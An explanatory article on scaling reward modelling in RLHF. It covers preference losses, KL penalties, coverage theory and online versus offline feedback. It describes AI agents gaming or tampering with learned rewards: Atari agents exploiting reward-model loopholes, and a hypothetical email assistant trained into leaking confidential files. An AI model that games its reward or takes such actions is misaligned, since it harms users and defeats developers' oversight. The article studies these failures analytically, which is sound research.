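# Scaling reward modelling with online, off-policy and natural-language feedback

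## Reward modelling and the 2018 plan to extend it to harder tasks

Reward modelling is a way to train an AI system on tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. People give feedback on examples of the system's behaviour, and a model learns from that feedback to score behaviour. Further training then adjusts the system until its behaviour earns high scores. Researchers first scaled the method up on video games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard stage in making chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitating written examples and practising on problems with checkable answers.

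The second half of the method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated room or a conversation. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, using a rule called its policy. A sequence of observations and actions is a trajectory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward. Atari games provide a reward because they keep score, but most useful tasks don't come with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well without being what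 people wanted.

These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to supervise in full and reward directly, so a learned model provides the reward instead. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The person could also call them equally good or say that they could not be compared, and the researchers discarded pairs judged impossible to compare. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and comparisons were just as useful for training the model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) similarly found, when they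 applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, that labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

A choice is not yet a score. The bridge between them is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives every step of a clip a number, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the totals for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

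$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so it gives 73% for totals of 3 and 2 and also for 13 and 12. A gap of three points gives 95%, and no gap gives 50%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

A score therefore has no absolute meaning. A total of 3 is good or bad only in comparison with another total. For language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt would leave every predicted choice unchanged.

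Training the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that people actually made come out as probable. With a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded comparisons. In the example with totals of 3 and 2, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the higher-scoring clip and 1.31 if the person picked the other. Each correction raises the score of what people preferred relative to what they rejected, and the correction is larger where the prediction was further off. According to Lambert, most preference tuning of language models still uses models of this type.

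The formula assumes that people's choices reflect a single hidden score plus some noise, and the noise is considerable. On four-way choices about text, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers less often, 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error in the formula by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%, however large the gap in scores. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, even on obvious pairs.

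### Training against the learned score

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train an agent on a reward model's scores. In the 2017 design, three processes ran in parallel: the agent acted and the algorithm updated its policy, a person compared pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far.

With a language model the same parts take a different form. The policy is the language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the finished answer. Training starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and developers want to keep that fluency. They therefore subtract a cost for drifting away from the starting point:

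$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward if the trained model is ten times as likely as the reference model to write the answer, and 1.4 points if it is a million times as likely. A one-point gain in score would outweigh the first penalty but not the second.

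This KL penalty is used because the reward model has learned from a limited range of text and may be badly wrong outside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit those errors. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only its style. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in pursuit of a wrong score, but it cannot correct the score.

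How tight the limit is depends on $\beta$, and the dependence is steep. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by its score. An extra point of score makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this relation to express the score in terms of the policy, then trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

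### The 2018 proposal and its two assumptions

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether reward modelling could extend from games to work such as answering email, writing software or running a business. Three of them had taken part in the 2017 experiments. They called the difficulty the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Agents can reach high scores in surprising ways, and only the user's intentions determine whether a surprising solution is brilliant or useless. AlphaGo, the Go program, once played a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour, while other agents have scored highly by exploiting a bug in their simulator.

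The proposal separates learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the agent does. Developers can then replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the reward model, or check the reward model separately when something goes wrong. The user also only has to judge the result, because the reinforcement learning algorithm handles credit assignment, which means tracing a result back to the earlier actions that caused it.

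Leike and colleagues base this plan on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They reason that most people manage to work out what others want, and that machine learning, given enough labelled data, has done well on concepts that are hard to define, such as the visible difference between cats and dogs. They also argue that if at least one course of behaviour is acceptable to the user, then some reward function exists that rewards only acceptable behaviour, and a perfect optimiser of that function would behave acceptably. This is true but establishes very little, because it doesn't show that a neural network can represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data and apply it correctly to new situations. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this is where the difficulty lies.

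The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. Similarly, in computer science, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The paper acknowledges that a yes-or-no answer can be as hard to judge as to find, but argues that the assumption holds again if the user also requires an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to assess than to produce. That argument depends on readers being able to recognise bad explanations, which needs to be tested experimentally.

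The paper considers only one agent serving one user and sets aside the question of whose preferences should count. It presents its proposal as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modelling can scale, and warns against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### Five obstacles

The first obstacle Leike and colleagues list is the *amount of feedback*. With unlimited data of the right kind, even a lookup table could serve as a reward model, so the practical question is how accurate a reward model can be with a realistic amount of feedback. The *feedback distribution* is a separate obstacle. A learned model gives meaningful predictions only for inputs that resemble its training data, and an improving agent keeps reaching situations that its earlier behaviour never produced, so the labelled data may not represent what the trained agent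 will do. These shifts also affect the agent's policy, but one can sometimes retrain a policy if the reward model is still sound, which isn't an option when the reward model itself fails.

*Reward hacking* means getting more reward than the user intended by exploiting a loophole. The authors distinguish two forms. In reward gaming, the reward model gives a high score to some undesirable behaviour and the agent finds it. They reproduce a graph from Atari experiments in which this happened. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with how the reward is computed by changing the feedback, the code or the memory that stores the reward. Their example is Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score. In 2018 they thought such cases somewhat contrived. They were much more worried about reward gaming, which they called possibly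 the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

*Unacceptable outcomes* are rarely a problem in simulation, where one can always restart the program. In the real world, a personal assistant could send an email that it should never have written, and a cooking robot could use a poisonous ingredient. An agent has to learn about such outcomes without first causing them. The last problem is the *reward-result gap*, where the agent misbehaves even though the reward model is right, for instance because its training stalled or it explored too little to find the behaviour with the highest reward.

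### What each kind of feedback is meant to fix

The paper sets ten approaches against the five obstacles. For feedback during training (online), feedback about behaviour that has not occurred (off-policy) and feedback in ordinary language, the pairings are these:

| Obstacle | Online feedback | Off-policy feedback | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | yes | | yes |
| Feedback distribution | yes | | yes |
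| Reward hacking | yes | yes | |
| Unacceptable outcomes | | yes | |
| Reward-result gap | | | |

The other seven approaches are using existing data such as films and prose; hierarchical feedback, given at several levels of detail; model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent plans with a learned model of its environment; side-constraints that block certain actions outright; adversarial training, which deliberately searches for failures; estimates of the reward model's own uncertainty; and inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that affect how a model generalises. Each "yes" indicates a hoped-for benefit, and the paper describes all ten approaches as directions to explore.

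A frozen reward model no longer changes while the agent trains against it, so any loophole the agent finds stays open. With online feedback, people keep labelling what the current agent does. The reward model then adapts to the situations the agent now reaches, and a person who sees an attempt at hacking can mark it down. This directly addresses reward hacking and the feedback distribution, but the claim about the amount of feedback has less support. According to the 2018 plan, timely feedback could become prohibitively expensive unless the agent helps to decide when to ask for it, perhaps by asking where the reward model is uncertain.

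Online feedback also comes only after the agent has acted, which is too late when the outcome is unacceptable. Leike and colleagues therefore want users to be able to say that an outcome is bad before it ever happens, so that an agent that plans ahead could recognise it in its plans and avoid it. Users might volunteer such warnings when they foresee a pitfall, or a generative model of the environment could produce hypothetical scenes for them to judge. Leike and colleagues note that a model depicting states no agent has visited is working outside its training data, so its videos might leave out important details or make no sense to a viewer. They suggest that it may be more practical to give warnings in words, much as people learn about dangers from stories. Oddly, their table does not list off-policy feedback as helping with the feedback distribution, although they describe that obstacle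 as the need for a reward model that is accurate on states the agent has never visited.

The 2018 plan describes several uses for natural language. A user could state the task in words, and the reward model would score behaviour against that instruction. Instructions would then arrive through a separate channel, which should be easier to protect from forgery than the agent's observations. Users could also comment on behaviour in words, which comes naturally to people. If a system could translate those comments into the rigid format that reward models train on, people could provide more feedback per minute. A more speculative benefit concerns unfamiliar inputs, which might become very rare if the reward model represents situations in language and its training data cover the range of ordinary paragraphs densely enough. Another hoped-for benefit is that people would find such a model easier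 to inspect, provided that its verbal explanations are not just rationalisations.

Reward modelling requires a person who can tell a good outcome from a bad one, and for some tasks no unaided person can. For these tasks, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user judge harder ones. For example, to reward an agent for writing a fantasy novel, the user would have to read and assess a whole book for every attempt. Instead, assistant agents summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the user judges the novel with their help. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling. The finished agent may then help the user judge something harder still.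 The evaluation must cover every aspect of the task, because the new agent could handle any unchecked aspect arbitrarily. Errors must also not grow from one generation of agents to the next, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether they would.

### Two meanings of "off-policy"

In the 2018 proposal, off-policy feedback is meant to warn the agent about states it has never visited. In work on language models, "off-policy" refers to training a model on comparisons between texts it did not write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs of answers from the model in training or from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version) of it. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes the usual alternative as a fixed set of good answers, often from stronger models, that the model in training is unlikely to produce itself.

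In both cases, the feedback is about behaviour that the current policy did not produce, but the motives are nearly opposite. A user who warns an agent about a poisonous ingredient chooses that case because the agent has not visited it. A developer who trains on another model's answers uses them because they are cheap and available, and accepts the mismatch with the current policy.

A model can gain much less from training on another model's text than on its own. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM-9B on comparisons written by another model, aya-3B, with everything else unchanged. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own text had improved them in 10 of 14 settings. But text from elsewhere sometimes works better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*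 (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources on several models, using an automatic judge instead of human labellers. For Llama-3, Meta's open model, one round of training on its own answers raised the win rate on a standard test by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for existing answers from elsewhere. Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the others. After that first round on outside answers, Zephyr too gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs variety early in this kind of training, which its own answers do not yet offer, and quality later. The outside texts in these experiments were ordinary answers to ordinary prompts, so the results have no bearing on whether a warning about an outcome that has never occurred can keep an agent from causing it.

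## How a reward model that fits its data can still mislead an agent

A reward model can predict people's choices on its training examples almost perfectly and still lead an agent to do something nobody wants. Leike and colleagues warned that a reward model that captures most of the objective, but not all of it, can lead an agent to "undesirable degenerate solutions". A reward model is degenerate in this sense if the user does not want the behaviour it scores highest, even if it scores all other behaviour correctly.

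### Three behaviours and one wrong score

A hypothetical email assistant can do three things with a message: write a useless reply (A), write a useful reply (B) or forward a confidential file to a stranger (C). The reference policy, which is the assistant before reward training, almost never does C, so nobody has labelled it. The reward model scores A and B correctly, but it has to extrapolate a score for C and gets it badly wrong.

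| Behaviour | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | −10 | +3 |

The score for C is off by 13 points, but C occurs only once in a thousand messages, so the mean absolute error on reference data is 0.013. If a developer tests the reward model on 200 fresh samples from the reference policy, there is an 82% chance that the samples contain no C and the measured error is zero.

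Now the assistant trains against these scores with a KL penalty, so the best policy again reweights each reference probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the products are 0.600 for A, 1.085 for B and 0.020 for C. They add up to 1.705, which leaves C with 1.2% of the probability. Smaller values of $\beta$ let the policy move further:

| Policy | A | B | C | Predicted reward | True reward |
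|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% | 1.05 | −0.27 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 1.8% | 33.1% | 65.1% | 2.3 | −6.2 |

At $\beta = 1$ training has helped, because the assistant writes more useful replies and the extra leaks don't yet outweigh that benefit. True reward peaks at about this point and then collapses, while predicted reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only predicted reward would see steady progress. Researchers have since measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in language models. The reward model is the same in every row, and only how hard the assistant trained against it differs.

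Suppose the developer collects all the labels in advance. A thousand samples from the reference policy will miss C 37% of the time. If C appears, and the reward model learns the true score from that one label (an optimistic assumption for a neural network), the best policy at $\beta = 0.3$ writes a useful reply 95% of the time and scores 0.95 instead of −6.2.

Online feedback finds C with far fewer samples. A batch of 200 samples from the $\beta = 1$ policy has a 91% chance of including C, because training has already made C twelve times as common. But C has to happen before anyone can label it, and in those 200 messages the assistant would leak a file 2.4 times on average. Timing also matters, because if the developer went straight to $\beta = 0.3$ and asked for labels afterwards, the assistant would leak files in about two out of three messages.

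A question about C, or a written rule against forwarding confidential files, doesn't require a leak. But somebody must think of C, or a search procedure must find it, and the reward model must then recognise C when it appears in a form that the question or rule didn't describe.

Online feedback is also more likely to expose behaviour that the reward model overrates than behaviour it underrates, because the samples come from the current policy. The example shows only the first case, where feedback exposes C because the reward model overrates it. If C were instead worth +10 and the reward model gave it −3, the $\beta = 1$ policy would try C about once in 34,000 messages, and 200 samples would have a 0.6% chance of including it.

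### Coverage, and why a small error is not enough

Coverage describes how well the labelled data represent what the trained agent will do. The simplest coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability of an answer under the trained policy $\pi$ and its probability under the distribution $\mu$ that produced the data:

$$\kappa(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

In the example the largest ratio is the one for C, which is 12 at $\beta = 1$ and 651 at $\beta = 0.3$. The coefficient limits how much an error can grow between the data and the trained policy. If $\hat r$ is the learned score and $r^*$ the true reward, then

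$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r^*| \;\le\; \kappa(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,|\hat r - r^*|$$

All the error in the example is on C, so the two sides are equal. An error of 0.013 on the data becomes 0.15 at $\beta = 1$ and 8.5 at $\beta = 0.3$. The last two values equal the gaps between predicted and true reward in the table.

A low error on the data therefore does not guarantee low regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy. Even a large reduction in error can help only modestly. In the example, C overtakes B as the most likely behaviour once $\beta$ falls below 0.33. If C were a thousand times rarer, the mean error would be a thousand times smaller, at 0.000013, but C would still overtake B at $\beta = 0.155$. Roughly halving the penalty cancels a thousandfold reduction in error because the rarity of C enters the calculation only through its logarithm.

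A cap on the KL divergence is not enough to prevent this either. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy with a modest divergence can still give a single answer up to $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\pi(y|x)}$ times the probability that the reference policy gives it. The $\beta = 1$ policy has a KL divergence of only 0.14 from the reference. By their formula, another policy with the same divergence could give 1.2% of its probability to an answer that the reference policy writes over 100,000 times less often.

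The ratio is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every unlabelled answer as unknown, whereas reward models generalise. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a different coefficient that compares the squared reward errors under the target policy with those under the data, for every reward function the model could represent. This coefficient can be finite even when some answer never occurs in the data and $\kappa$ is infinite. Song and colleagues give a small case with three answers, one with features halfway between those of the other two. If scores depend linearly on those features, comparisons between two of the answers determine how the third compares. But this works only if the features are the right ones. In the invented example, useful and useless replies give the reward model no information about how to score a leaked file.

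The training data also has to cover prompts, but $\kappa$ does not account for this when the same prompts occur in training and in use. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of reward learning from numerical ratings, treats prompts and answers separately. When the reward model is chosen from a finite set of candidate functions, part of the paper's error bound shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, however many answers to each prompt people rate.

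### Why training on fixed comparisons needs broader data

Song and colleagues use coverage to compare two ways of training a language model on the same fixed set of comparisons. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The other method trains a reward model on them once, then has the language model write new answers for the reward model to score. They call this online reinforcement learning, although it collects no further feedback and the reward model stays frozen.

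They prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning $\kappa$ must have a finite limit across all possible policies, so the reference policy has to give some probability to every answer any policy might write. Reinforcement learning against a reward model needs only local coverage, meaning a reasonably small $\kappa$ for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

The proof for DPO uses three answers, of which the reference policy writes only two. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities imply the scores. Suppose the implied scores for those two answers are each 0.01 too low. This is an excellent fit, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it makes both answers about 10% less likely than they should be. The missing probability goes to the third answer, about which the data contain no information.

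Reinforcement learning closes this gap by computing the KL penalty on answers that the current model writes. An answer that the reference policy would never write then carries an infinite penalty. If the reward model's scores also stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues derive the guarantee

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le O\big(\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

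where $J$ is true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\hat\pi$ is the trained one, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference policy, and $\kappa$ is now the largest ratio for any policy within the allowed divergence.

Both results have limits. The result for DPO shows that a policy can fit the data well and still perform infinitely badly, but not that training would find such a policy. The infinite loss also comes from the KL term, since Song and colleagues assume that true rewards are bounded. Their guarantee for reinforcement learning can be too loose to be useful. In the invented example at $\beta = 1$, the divergence can be as high as 6, which allows a policy to choose C about 900 times as often as the reference policy does. Multiplying 900 by the root mean squared error of 0.41 gives an upper bound on the loss of roughly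 370 points, although true rewards only range from −10 to 1.

More importantly, sampling new answers cannot correct a wrong score unless someone labels them. The policies in the example's second table are what perfect reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model would produce, and at $\beta = 0.3$ the assistant leaks files most of the time. Song and colleagues argue that their theory helps explain why online methods suffer less from reward hacking, but it can explain only the reward hacking that occurs when a policy drifts to answers the reference policy would not generate. They leave methods that collect new preference labels to future work.

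Unlabelled answers from the current model seem to help training. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty, computed on such answers, to ordinary DPO. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49.

But coverage may not be the main reason for the gap between offline and online methods. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap. They attribute it instead to the part of the DPO loss that stands in for the KL penalty, which on offline data matches the penalty only while the policy remains near the reference. In a toy problem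 with four actions, the two pushed the policy in nearly the same direction when $\beta$ was high, but they diverged as $\beta$ fell and could oppose each other at low values. The proposed fix gives more weight to offline comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. Its proof assumes that the reference policy could write every answer that the trained policy can, so the fix offers no protection against an answer missing from the data altogether.

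### When the size of the errors matters

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how the KL penalty can fail if some errors are very large. Suppose the reference policy writes an answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. Writing it once in a thousand times instead raises the average score by about one point, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.006. If the answer's reference probability were $e^{-1000}$, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 0.99.

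A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than they would be under exponential decay. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high predicted reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true reward than that policy. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit.

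Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that the larger model would overrate. The best ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of less than 0.03 points. Catastrophic failure of this kind was therefore not an evident danger for those models, though the researchers caution that future reward models might differ. They also expect that training will often not lead to the particular policies in their proof.

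The other condition, independence, is harder to accept, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. It fails in the invented example because the one large error falls on the worst behaviour, even though no score is above 3 and the tails are therefore very light. A reward model might well make its largest errors on harmful behaviour if such behaviour is rare in the data, and limiting the size of scores would not prevent this.

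### What changes when each batch brings new labels

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the data change as the policy does. In each round, the latest policy writes pairs of answers, an annotator compares them, and DPO updates the policy on the new comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that each update can improve coverage for the next one. A large enough first batch moves the policy into a region around the target policy where coverage is better everywhere. Samples from this region carry more information about the target, so the next update brings the policy even closer to it.

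Collecting new batches saves many comparisons when high precision matters. A learner that samples only from the reference policy needs a number of comparisons that grows like $\kappa/\epsilon^2$ to bring the error in the policy's parameters down to $\epsilon$, where $\kappa$ is now a related coefficient based on the answers' features. With new batches, the number grows like the larger of $\kappa\ln(R/\epsilon)$ and $R^2/\epsilon^2$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the reference policy. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions come to 100,000 and about 3,900. They are not real sample sizes, because the theorem's conditions include a constant that reaches about 2,800 before the number of features is taken into account. Both learners still need on the order of $\kappa$ comparisons before they can learn much at all.

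The proof requires people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the annotator to apply the right preferences. If the annotator's preferences are wrong, the policy converges on those. The policy's preferences must also be a linear function of known features, and the model must be able to represent the target policy. Real language models don't meet these conditions. In the accompanying experiments, which used a reward model as annotator, DPO with new batches still kept improving while the offline version stalled. The theorem is about DPO and doesn't directly cover designs that train a separate reward model on each batch and then apply reinforcement learning.

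Kim and colleagues also assume that the target policy's own answers vary in every feature, and this assumption matters more for rare dangers. The number of comparisons needed grows as this variation shrinks. Suppose that C in the invented example has a feature of its own. A policy trained on the true rewards at $\beta = 1$ would choose C about once in 37 million messages, so the number of comparisons needed would be extremely large. The theorem helps explain how an agent gets better at finding good answers, but it is of little use for behaviour that a good agent would almost never show. New labels catch C in the example because the wrong score makes the assistant choose it more often.

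Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution of prompts and answers, designed in advance so that no answer's score remains very uncertain. With this addition, two rounds are enough and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on coverage. This formalises the idea of asking about C without waiting for it to appear. However, the designer has to know the relevant features and solve an optimisation problem for every prompt.

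Designing new examples in this way is different from choosing which recorded examples to label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that if a pool of recorded behaviour lacks some feature that the best policy uses, no choice of which examples to label can make up for it. The pool must cover what the best policy does, but it can omit bad behaviour if the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers the score of anything the data do not support. A pessimistic reward model would give C a low score because C is rare.

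Pessimism also has drawbacks. Song and colleagues note that earlier work proved a guarantee of this narrower kind, but with an algorithm too demanding to run on language models. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a more practical version, which adds a term to training that lowers the scores of answers unlikely under the data, including rare answers that are excellent. When new labels are available, they therefore recommend optimism, which encourages the policy to try unexplored answers so that people can judge them. Optimism would find the underrated version of C, worth +10, but it would also have the assistant forward a confidential file so that people could judge that action.

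## Atari games: a reward model updated during training against a frozen one

The early case for online feedback rested on two sets of Atari experiments, from 2017 and 2018. Researchers can hide a game's score from the agent during training and use it afterwards as the true reward. They can also replace the human labeller with a program that reads the score and always prefers the clip that earned more points. These synthetic labels are cheap and contain no mistakes, and both teams used them for experiments that needed many runs.

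### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. People, mostly contractors, made 5,500 comparisons for each game and 700 for each robot task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. At US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, while the computing cost $25. For each game, people made the first 500 comparisons on an untrained agent's behaviour and the rest at a decreasing rate as the agent improved.

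To choose which clips to show, the researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most.

With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. On Pong and Beamrider, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but on Breakout and Space Invaders none of the label counts tried was enough. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing score, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

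To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, the researchers ran a version that collected all of them at the start of training, so the reward model never changed afterwards. This version performed poorly. In Pong, a player scores by hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

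According to Christiano and colleagues, a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player misses almost every ball, so early clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model trained on these clips probably learns that missing the ball is bad but little about winning points. An agent that never misses and keeps a volley going endlessly would then get close to the highest possible score from the reward model.

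Wrong labels cannot explain this, since the labels were synthetic. A shortage of labels is also an unlikely cause, because the version without updates had 5,000, and 3,300 were enough for Pong when they were collected throughout training. The evidence is still fairly thin because the researchers averaged only three runs per game and the endless volleys appeared only sometimes.

### Adding demonstrations

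A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine games. The team, which shared three members with the first, kept six of the earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, all of which are hard to explore. An agent that acts at random in these three hardly ever reaches anything worth rewarding, so a person comparing its clips has little reason to prefer one over another.

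To address this, they started from demonstrations by an expert game tester, who had played three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these. An annotator then compared 500 pairs of clips from the imitating agent's play, and the reward model trained on those comparisons. Training continued for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps with rewards from the current reward model, then the reward model trained further on a growing set of labels, which reached 6,800 by the end. Some runs also added automatic labels by pairing a clip of the agent's early play with a clip from a demonstration and recording the demonstration as better.

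With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents outscored pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations badly hurt performance unless the researchers also used automatic labels. The agents reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which Ibarz and colleagues point out is impossible even with perfect imitation. However, the demonstrator scored poorly in both games, averaging −8 in Pong, which is a losing score.

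The team did not use an ensemble to select clips, having found that it was no better than choosing at random and slowed down the updates. In 2017, it had also worsened performance on some tasks. The 2018 plan suggested that estimates of the reward model's uncertainty might help decide when to ask for feedback, but the results with ensembles, which estimate uncertainty crudely, gave this idea little support.

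### A new agent on a finished reward model

In their best-known test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should have had an advantage, because its reward model had been trained on the full set of labels before the agent started, whereas the original agent had started with a reward model trained on only the first batch.

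The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained online, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training continued in those three games, predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model. The same thing happened with the invented email assistant, but here the reward model had already been trained on a full course of online feedback.

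This result casts doubt on the 2018 plan's claim that developers can keep a reward model when they switch to a more capable agent. The new agents in this test were no more capable than the old ones, and replacing the agent still failed in three of the nine games.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied why a reward model that worked for one agent can fail for the next. They used synthetic labels in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. First agents that trained for 8 million steps in total ran better than those that trained for 1 million, but new agents did worse when trained on the reward models from the longer runs.

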